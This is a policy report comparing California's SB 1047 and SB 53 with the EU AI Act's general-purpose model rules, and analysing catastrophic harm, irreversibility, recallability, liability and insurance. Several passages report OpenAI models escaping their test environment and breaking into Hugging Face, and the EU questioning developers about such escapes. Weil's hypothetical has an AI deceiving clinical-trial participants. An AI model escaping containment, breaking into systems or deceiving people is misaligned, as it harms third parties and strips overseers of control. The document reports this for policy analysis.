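# How frontier AI laws treat catastrophic and unrecallable harms

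## The laws compared and what they cover

Frontier AI laws are statutes aimed at the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, coding assistants and autonomous software agents. Most earlier AI regulation covers specific uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. A general-purpose model has no single use, so these laws address dangers from the model itself, including expert help with a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, and a system that its operators can no longer control. Two of the three compared here come from California, where many of the leading developers have their headquarters. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The third is the part of the European Union's AI Act that covers general-purpose models, together with a voluntary code that fills in its details.

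Legislators writing these laws have to decide which harms, if any, must be dealt with before anyone outside the company can use a model, and which can be left to reports, lawsuits and fines afterward. They might sort harms by size (deaths or dollars), by permanence (whether anyone can undo the damage), or by whether the developer can still withdraw the model once something goes wrong. These tests can give different answers. A chatbot on a company's own servers might contribute to deaths, which are irreversible, even though the company can switch it off within the hour. A downloadable model that helps with petty fraud does modest, repairable damage, but no one can withdraw it. This section examines which of these tests lawmakers used.

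### Weights, release and timing

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model produces useful outputs. SB 53, reproduced in full in the online AI legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a weight as a numerical parameter that changes through training and helps determine how inputs become outputs. Anyone with a complete copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, train it further on new data (fine-tuning) and remove its safeguards.

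A developer can release a model in two ways. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers and users send it requests over the internet, so the provider can block an abusive customer, patch a fault or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download. The publisher can take down the download page, but existing copies will still run on machines it can't see or control. SB 53 uses "deploy" for both kinds of release. It defines the term as making a frontier model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with ...", and excludes only access that serves mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

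Lawyers call a duty *ex ante* when it applies before any harm occurs, as with the rule that a driver must hold a licence. An *ex post* remedy follows a harm or violation, as when an injured pedestrian sues or a court imposes a fine. SB 1047 relied heavily on ex ante duties and would have required a developer to have a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol in place before training began. SB 53 has some of each kind, requiring a developer to publish a report on a new model before or at deployment and to tell the state about certain incidents within 15 days of discovering them. An ex post remedy can also enforce an ex ante duty, as when a developer is fined for failing to publish a safety report.

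### The instruments and their present status

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The Assembly passed it on 28 August 2024 and the Senate the next day, according to the enrolled text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting among other things that it picked out models by cost and scale. The bill is still a useful comparison because it went further than anything California has enacted since. It would have forbidden a developer to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", roughly mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener thinks Newsom should have gone with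 the original draft.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is Wiener's second attempt. He announced its main provisions, which drew on a working group that Newsom had convened, in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The act is binding but works mostly through disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies gain the power to check the companies' claims. The heaviest civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it.

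Two other states have followed. New York's RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores built on SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in April 2026. In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is a much broader law. Most of it concerns "high-risk systems", which the Act identifies by their use in fields such as hiring, credit or border control. Chapter V concerns general-purpose models, and its strictest rules apply to models "with systemic risk". Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a systemic-risk model to a powerful jet engine, which can go into many kinds of craft and may be dangerous before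 anyone knows which. Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models already on the market before August 2025 get a transition period, so how the Act treats a model depends on when it was released as well as who developed it.

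Enforcement has so far consisted of questions to providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. On 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that information requests always come first and that formal investigations are also possible.

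The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, appeared on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, with the safety and security chapter meant only for providers of systemic-risk models. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, though companies that decline must still comply and show it by other means. By July 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI had accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed any of the code.

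### Who falls under each law

All three laws select models by training compute, the number of elementary arithmetic operations that the hardware performs during training. SB 1047 also regulated computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, which gives a sense of scale. A cluster running at that rate would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum.

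| Instrument | Training compute | Money test | Who can revise the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million | A state agency, by regulation |
| SB 1047, fine-tuned versions of covered models | At least 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning | Fine-tuning cost above $10 million | A state agency, by regulation |
| SB 53, frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | None | The legislature, on yearly advice |
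| SB 53, large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, affiliates included | The legislature, on yearly advice |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations (a presumption) | None | The European Commission, by delegated act |

The EU threshold, unlike the Californian ones, is a presumption that can be challenged. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having the high-impact capabilities that mark systemic risk, but the provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. The EU threshold is also ten times lower, so it covers many more models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that in October 2025 outside analysts thought only a few models had passed 10^26, including recent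 ones from OpenAI and xAI, and it expected other major laboratories to follow soon.

The laws count the operations used to train a model, although the worry is about what the model can do. The best explanation in the statutes is a list in SB 53 of what California's Department of Technology must weigh when it reviews the definitions each year, starting by January 2027. Under these criteria, a developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Compute meets the first two criteria well and the third tolerably. A test of capabilities would do badly on the first, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists.

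A compute threshold is a weak test because compute is only a proxy for danger. The Carnegie Endowment pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models fell below California's 10^26 threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. More efficient training methods could also produce more capable models below the threshold. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation.

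SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, which works out to one dollar per 10^18 operations. Once computing became cheaper than that, a model just over the compute threshold would have fallen below the cost threshold, and the bill would not have covered it. The state agency could have reset the compute threshold from 2027, but the bill fixed the cost threshold, apart from yearly increases for inflation. SB 53 replaced the training-cost test with one based on the company's revenue.

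The law places more duties on frontier developers with higher revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also publish and follow a written safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and only they face the civil penalty. A revenue threshold is a sensible way to spare small firms, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A laboratory with modest revenue could train a model above 10^26 operations and put the weights online, and it would have only the lighter duties even though nobody could recall the model.

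The laws also differ over people who modify a model after downloading it. SB 1047 treated a heavily fine-tuned version as a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning as its developer. A less heavily fine-tuned copy was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer still had to consider such copies when testing for risk. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 total, but a developer is a "frontier developer" only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing power itself. Someone who downloads a frontier model and retrains it on a small budget is therefore not a frontier developer under the act.

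None of these thresholds depends on how the developer plans to release the model, so a hosted model and an open-weight model of the same size, from companies with the same revenue, meet the same thresholds. To decide what each law would cover, lawmakers used the size of the model or the company as a rough guide to the scale of the harm.

### Amendments and federal preemption up to December 2026

SB 53 had its first hard test in July 2026, when two OpenAI models under internal evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state said the episode did not meet the act's reporting threshold. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The legislative session ended ten days later. In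 November Ziosi still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, amended the EU's law by postponing the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and adding new prohibitions, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The general-purpose chapter already applied and kept its dates, and the 10^25 presumption appears to be unchanged.

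In the United States, the larger uncertainty is preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 then created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous". Neither measure repeals a state law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objects that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

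A federal statute could limit state AI laws, and the leading candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or deployment in response to "an imminent catastrophic risk". Broadband Breakfast reports that Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. SB 53 consists largely of disclosure and incident-reporting requirements. How much of it would survive might depend on how "new" is interpreted, since SB 53 was already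 in force when the bill was introduced.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and Trahan published an outline that would turn Section 9(b) into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would be preempted. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that she has not released the full text, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as legislating in the absence of a comprehensive federal law. Under a floor, someone, probably a court, would have to decide whether SB 53 protects the public more than the federal act does, which could be hard if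 one is stricter on disclosure and the other on emergency powers.

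## Size, permanence and recallability, and why they affect timing

People who write about AI risk often use "catastrophic", "irreversible" and "out of control" almost interchangeably, although the words describe different properties.

### Three properties, and three things to recall

The size of a harm is how much people lose if it happens, in deaths, injuries or money. Expected harm is the size multiplied by the probability. A guaranteed loss of $1 billion and a 1% chance of losing $100 billion have the same expected harm, although the larger loss might bankrupt a company that could easily pay for the smaller one.

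A harm is reversible if someone can undo or repair its effects with tolerable expense and effort. Reversibility is a matter of degree. An engineer can restore a deleted database from a backup in an afternoon, and a country can rebuild a wrecked power station in a few years, but nobody can revive a dead patient. Compensation does not make a harm reversible. When a court orders a hospital to pay a widow for her husband's death, the payment moves part of the loss to the hospital and gives other hospitals a reason to be careful.

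Recallability is a property of whatever caused the harm or might cause it. A model is recallable if its developer can still take it out of circulation, which is possible for a hosted model but not for an open-weight one. A developer can also lose this ability through theft, because shutting down its own servers doesn't stop a stolen copy of the model from running.

A developer might want to recall the model, the information it has already produced, or the harm itself. Suppose a hosted model gives a customer a working method for making a toxin. The provider can close his account and, if necessary, withdraw the model so that no other customer gets the same answer, but he will still have the method. If he poisons someone, the harm is reversible only if doctors have an antidote. Even with a hosted model, the provider can stop only future outputs. That control is very useful against a fraudster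 who needs thousands of new messages every week, but much less useful against someone who needs only one answer.

Information that nobody can recall may still lose its value. A bank can't retrieve a leaked password but can cancel it in minutes. A software company can patch a flaw that a model has revealed, though some customers will install the patch months late. The nearest equivalent for a pathogen recipe is a vaccine, which takes far longer to develop.

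### Four cases

| Case | Is the harm large? | Is the harm reversible? | Is the source recallable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person dies after following a chatbot's advice | No | No | Yes, if the model is hosted |
| A faulty AI agent causes a $1 billion outage, which engineers repair | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model is hosted |
| A thief copies a model's weights and has not used them | No harm yet | No harm yet | No |
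| Someone engineers a pandemic with a model's help | Yes | No | No, for the pathogen and the method |

A single death is permanent, and courts deal with such cases all the time. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) mentions seven families who sued frontier developers in November 2025, alleging that their chatbots induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Those suits can't bring anyone back, but a large company can pay the damages and has a reason to change its product. If permanence alone justified a duty before release, the same reasoning would cover ladders and every other product that can kill one person.

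The outage is large by most standards, but its victims get their service back. A developer with $10 billion could compensate them in full, while one with $50 million could not. Whether lawsuits are an adequate response therefore depends at least as much on the size of the loss relative to the developer's resources as on its absolute size.

The stolen weights are the hardest case for any test based on harm, because no outsider has been harmed yet and there is nobody to compensate. But the developer can no longer prevent misuse of the copy. If a stranger misuses it two years later, a court can examine whether the developer guarded its servers properly, but neither the court nor the developer can retrieve the file. Of the three properties, only recallability distinguishes this situation from one in which nothing was stolen.

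In the pandemic case, the harm is enormous, the deaths are permanent, and the pathogen spreads by itself. Once it is spreading, it makes little difference whether the model was hosted, because the method and the pathogen would still be in circulation even if the provider withdrew the model within the hour.

### Why the threat of a lawsuit may be too weak

Ex post remedies can encourage prevention, because a developer that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to avoid it. A legislature could therefore, in principle, leave the choice of precautions to the developer. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in a law journal in 1984) examined when this works. He identified four factors that should decide between lawsuits and safety regulation: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether a company could pay in full for the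 harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. He thought the existing division was broadly sensible, with lawsuits controlling most ordinary accidents and regulators directly constraining serious hazards to health and the environment.

Inability to pay matters most for very large harms. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because it has only a hundred million of its own to lose. Applied to a frontier developer, the argument has four steps:

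1. A developer decides how much to spend on safety by comparing the cost with what it expects to pay if something goes wrong.
2. It cannot pay more than its assets and its insurance.
3. Its model could cause harm well above that amount.
4. It therefore expects to pay for only part of the harm it expects to cause, so it will spend too little on safety, or release a model that it should have held back.

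To put the same argument in algebra, let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, *h* the harm, *y* the developer's assets and *q* the chance that victims sue. Society does best when *x + p(x)h* is as small as possible. A developer that cares only about its own costs will instead minimise *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, where *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the assets.

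Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the expected liability is only $100 million, because the developer can pay no more than its assets. A $300 million safeguard that eliminated the risk would be worth its cost to the public, but the developer would save money by not buying it. If victims sued successfully only half the time, the expected liability would fall to $50 million. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expected suits to fail where harm is hard to trace to its source or spread over many people. Harm that passes through an anonymous user of a downloaded model could easily be hard to trace.

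Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, points out in Noema magazine that once a catastrophe is big enough to bankrupt a company, making it worse has no effect on the company's finances. Suppose a developer takes a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, which is more than it could pay. If the possible harm doubled to $200 billion, its expected liability would not change. A certain loss of $1 billion has the same expected harm as the original risk, but the developer would have to pay all of it. Liability is therefore weakest against rare, huge harms, even when their average cost is no greater than that of frequent small ones.

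The form of liability matters too. Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that the negligence rule gives companies with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because doing so frees them from liability entirely. Suppose the same developer could halve its risk, from 1% to 0.5%, for $60 million. Under strict liability, the safeguard would reduce its expected liability by only $50 million, so it would decline. Under negligence, the safeguard would save it the full $100 million if courts regarded it as reasonable care. But that depends on courts knowing what reasonable care is. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his own research, argues that victims would struggle to identify a reasonable precaution that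 would have prevented their injury, and that under current law simply not building the system doesn't count as one.

Regulation can also fall short when the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is. In Shavell's model, the regulator sets one standard for all companies, so the safer ones spend too much on precautions and the more dangerous ones too little. Liability lets each company adjust its spending to its own risk, so the best policy usually combines a fairly modest standard for everyone with the threat of lawsuits, which pushes riskier companies to do more. Liability loses this advantage if every company could cause more harm than it could pay for. Companies with equal assets would then face the same maximum bill, and the most dangerous would have no more reason to take care than the least dangerous. The model implies that lawsuits would then add nothing to a well-chosen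 safety standard. But real developers also cause plenty of ordinary harm, for which lawsuits still work. And a regulator that can examine individual models, as the European Commission now can, doesn't have to treat them all alike.

How far the argument applies depends on the developer's assets. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for $100 billion in harm, and its shareholders would strongly want to avoid that. A laboratory with $500 million could pay no more than that amount, so its expected liability for the same 1% risk would be $5 million. SB 53 imposes lighter duties on frontier developers with lower revenue. Revenue differs from assets, but many of these developers will be the ones that liability deters least.

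Shavell's argument supports duties before release for harms that are large relative to the developer's assets or hard to trace back to the developer, whether or not those harms are permanent. A repairable loss of $100 billion leaves the same gap between harm and liability as a permanent one, and a death counts only as the damages a court would award for it.

### The value of waiting

The case for treating irreversible choices differently comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land when nobody knows how much people will value it in future. An owner who preserves the land can still build on it after learning more about its value, but an owner who builds cannot restore it. Keeping the choice open has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and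 benefits leaves out. Claude Henry published a closely related result in the same year.

Economists call this quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the consequences are uncertain and there is an opportunity to learn more. It does not depend on risk aversion.

Suppose that releasing a model yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is, having it in circulation also causes harm of 20 in the first period and 100 in the second, regardless of when the developer released it.

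| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recallable release, withdrawn if dangerous | 10 − 2 = 8 | 90% of 10 = 9 | 17 |
| Unrecallable release | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 8 |
| Wait, learn, and release only if safe | 0 | 90% of 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release anyway | 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 |

If the developer can recall the model, it should release at once. It earns 8 on average in the first period, learns whether the model is dangerous, and continues only if it is safe. If the developer can't recall the model, discovering the danger after release doesn't help, and the average value of releasing at once falls to 8. That would pass a simple cost-benefit test, since 8 is more than 0, but waiting one period to find out first is better, because it is worth 9.

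With these costs and benefits, waiting is better than an unrecallable release if the probability of danger is above about 9%. For a recallable release, the threshold is 50%. The same evidence of danger can therefore justify withholding a model's weights while allowing a hosted version of it.

For waiting to be worthwhile, the developer also has to learn something from it. Fisher and Hanemann pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that Arrow and Fisher's 1974 paper assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. If the only way to learn about a model is to release it, waiting is worth 0 in the example, and even an unrecallable release is better. If tests are imperfect but never flag a safe model, they would have to catch eight out of nine dangerous ones for waiting to be as good as an unrecallable release.

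AI developers are somewhere between these extremes. They can learn a good deal from testing before release. The July 2026 escape gave OpenAI information about its models before any public release, although Hugging Face still suffered a break-in. Developers have more difficulty finding out in advance what millions of strangers will try to do with a model. They could learn this by first offering a hosted version, which they can still withdraw. In the example, this approach earns the full 17 if the developer publishes the weights in the second period only when the model has proved safe. A law that requires a delay therefore achieves little unless developers test their models during the delay and are free to act on the results.

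Size matters again if the potential harm is large enough. If a dangerous model caused a loss of 1,000 in the second period instead of 100, the average value of an unrecallable release would be −82. Keeping the model off the market for good, which is worth 0, would then be better even if nobody ever learned anything more. In that case, the reason to hold back is the expected loss, not quasi-option value.

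The theory has limits beyond the choice of numbers. Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for simple cases, such as an all-or-nothing choice, and later economists found that it can fail when the decision-maker chooses how much to invest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift benefits between the present and the future. Publishing weights is close to all-or-nothing, so the original result fits it fairly well, but the result may not hold for decisions about how much money to spend on a slightly larger model.

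### Permissionless innovation and its exception

Waiting also means losing benefits, which in the example are the 8 that the developer gives up in the first period. Those benefits might include medical treatments that arrive a year late, and the deaths of patients during that year are as permanent as deaths caused by a bad release. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has long argued that lawmakers should let innovators proceed by default, including in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He told Jared Meyer in an interview that restrictions should generally be "a last resort, not our first". Thierer and Wilt ask governments to give entrepreneurs "a clear green light" in a checklist for policymakers, also titled *Permissionless Innovation*.

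The opposite default is the precautionary principle, which in its strictest form would hold back a technology until its maker proved it harmless. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) presents precaution and permissionless innovation as the red and green lights of AI policy. An earlier post on the same blog, *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), acknowledges that both ideas are looser than that, and that precaution in particular comes in many versions.

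Thierer told Meyer that the default should not apply if someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm to society. According to *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, Reason's review of the book, he accepts precautions where regulators can show that a development could have "irreversible, immediate, and catastrophic consequences". The reviewer suggests drones flying directly above airport runways as a possible example, but objects that American regulators had banned nearly all commercial drones, although most pose no such risk.

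Read literally, this exception requires a harm to be permanent, large and quick to arrive. A single death isn't catastrophic in this sense, and engineers can repair the $1 billion outage, so neither would qualify. An engineered pandemic is large and permanent enough, but it may not be immediate enough if the person who causes it downloads a model today and takes two years to find a use for it. The stolen weights fit the exception even less well, since they have done no harm so far. Thierer concedes that irreversibility matters, but the exception as the reviewer states it is about irreversible consequences. The example above shows that an irreversible release can be enough to change the best decision.

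Thierer's default also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to intervene. For a recallable model, this seems about right. In the worked example, release is the better choice unless the model is more likely than not to be dangerous, so a regulator required to prove that would intervene at the right point. For an unrecallable model, the same burden would permit release at a 10%, 20% or 40% chance of danger, though waiting and learning would have been better in each case. Thierer's best reply is that regulators often can't learn anything useful by waiting. That is an empirical claim about testing, and it may be true of only some dangers.

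### Weil's proposal to repair tort law

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil also wants to avoid detailed regulation, but he starts from Shavell's problem. He says that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. His solution is for courts to make companies pay earlier, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

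Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages, so that the developer pays for the $2 billion risk as well as the injuries. A company can pay $2 billion much more easily than $1 trillion, and expecting such an award gives it a reason to reduce the risk beforehand.

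These figures depend on the smaller accident happening. If only one such deployment in ten led to a successful lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages for a risk valued at $2 billion. A court could make up the difference by awarding $20 billion, but that would bankrupt the $10 billion developer from the earlier example, bringing back the problem of inability to pay. The proposal works best where near misses are common and the developer can pay large awards.

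Weil acknowledges that American law is also an obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of the compensation, such as the 200 times in his example. In his summary of the research, Weil adds that no precedent exists for basing the award on harm that never happened, and he concludes that legislation is a more likely route than the courts.

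Weil defends asking juries to estimate the probability of a catastrophe on the grounds that regulators have to make the same estimate, and make it before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can study an actual failure. He is right that the jury will know more. But under the theory of quasi-option value, it also matters when that knowledge arrives. If the developer has already published the weights, the jury's better estimate can change the damages and influence the next developer, but it won't remove the copies already in circulation.

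The second part of the plan is compulsory liability insurance, and the required cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy the model only if it found an insurer or raised enough capital to insure itself. Weil calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. In this report's terms, it is an ex ante duty, and an insurer would decide whether the developer has met it. Requiring insurance would also bring in a more cautious decision-maker when a developer's managers underrate the risk.

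Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory cover improves a company's incentives to take care when insurers can observe how careful it is, but weakens those incentives when they can't. His 1986 paper gives the example of a utility with $200 million in assets that must buy $1 billion of cover. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its staff, the utility has less reason to train them than it had when its own $200 million was at stake. An insurer of frontier models would therefore need to know a great deal about how developers train, test and secure them.

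It would also need enough money. By 2026, Reti and Weil had concluded that traditional insurance can't handle the most extreme AI risks, and proposed catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, prefers the nuclear power model of compulsory insurance and strict, capped liability that falls on the developer alone. Weil rejects the cap because he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. But a cap doesn't change a company's incentives if it is higher than the amount that would bankrupt the company, so the disagreement matters only for losses that the company, its insurers or its investors could still pay.

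Others doubt parts of the scheme. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could sharply raise insurance costs for the people it is supposed to protect, and leave them worse off if the gain in safety is small. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told the group whose work led to SB 53 that insurance probably wouldn't work without liability behind it. Weil has kept to the overall plan and was due to present it again in a February 2026 talk (Harvard College, 2026).

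Weil concedes that the scheme works badly if developers expect few warning shots, his term for compensable accidents that reveal a much larger risk. In a discussion below his summary, he also agreed that a developer might find cheap ways to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. He said that courts should give heavy weight to whether the precautions that prevent the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk. He doesn't claim to know how common warning shots will be.

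Weil also says that tort law can't by itself stop developers from moving to countries with weaker rules, would start to fail if governments nationalised AI, and can't handle harms such as election interference. Two other limits concern models that can't be recalled. He thinks laboratories may be unable to protect their systems against hackers working for a foreign state, and that some prescriptive rules and government help with security may therefore be necessary. He also thinks a court could hold Meta liable if terrorists modified its published weights to build a bioweapon. But if Chinese laboratories learned from the same weights, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead, and its next model caused a disaster, no court would plausibly trace the disaster back to Meta. He therefore allows that some direct regulation of open-weight release may be warranted.

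## Which harms count as catastrophic in US state law

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 define "critical harm" and "catastrophic risk", respectively, in the same basic way. Each definition sets a minimum amount of harm and lists several ways an AI model could contribute to it, one of which must apply. Even a huge loss doesn't count if it happens in a way that isn't listed. Most of the duties in each bill depend on its definition.

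### The definitions clause by clause

The table compares the enrolled text of SB 1047, from the California Legislature, with AGORA's copy of SB 53.

| Element | SB 1047, "critical harm" | SB 53, "catastrophic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| What the term covers | A harm | A "foreseeable and material" risk of a harm |
| Link to the model | The model causes or materially enables the harm | The developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or deployment, materially contributes to the harm |
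| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million in damage, for cyberattacks and crimes | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| Adding up losses | A series of cyberattacks can count together | Losses must come from a single incident |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one |
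| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | On any target, but only without meaningful human oversight |
| Crimes | Any Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human oversight | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
| Remaining route | Other grave harms of comparable severity | The model evades the control of its developer or user |
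| Lost share value | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Inflation | Yearly adjustment from 2026 | No adjustment |

SB 1047 defines a kind of harm and addresses probability in other clauses, while SB 53 includes probability in the definition itself, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk before it has hurt anyone. SB 53 doesn't specify how likely the harm must be, so a developer has to decide for itself whether, for example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 51 deaths is "material".

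SB 1047 left "mass casualties" undefined, so a court might have had to decide whether 15 deaths were enough. Its weapons clause also required mass casualties, however much property damage a weapon caused. If terrorists had contaminated a port with radioactive material, killing nobody but causing $5 billion of damage, the attack would not have satisfied that clause, although it might have counted as a harm of "comparable severity". Under SB 53, the property damage would be enough if a frontier model had given the terrorists expert-level help.

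SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047 on cyberattacks in one important way. Suppose a criminal gets a model to write precise instructions for attacking a power grid and then directs the attack himself. SB 1047 covered this because it included attacks that people carry out with a model's instructions. SB 53 probably doesn't, because a human directs the attack throughout.

SB 53's list of crimes is also short. An unsupervised model that arranged arson causing $2 billion in damage would have met SB 1047's test, since arson is a Penal Code crime. Arson isn't on SB 53's list, so the fires would count only if they also involved a listed crime, such as murder, or if the model had evaded control.

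The act repeats its definition of catastrophic risk in the part of the Labor Code that protects employees who report dangers. There the definition applies to any foundation model of a frontier developer, including models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. An employee could therefore be protected for reporting a catastrophic risk from a smaller model that the company's published safety framework doesn't have to cover.

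### How the numbers changed

An earlier version of SB 53 set a higher casualty threshold. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 July hearing, describes a bill that required either more than 100 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property", from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". According to the analysis, this "high threshold" would capture only the most dire situations. The analysis also sets out amendments that lower the casualty number from 100 to 50. The committee discussed several other amendments at length, including outside audits and faster incident reports, but gave no reason there for halving the number.

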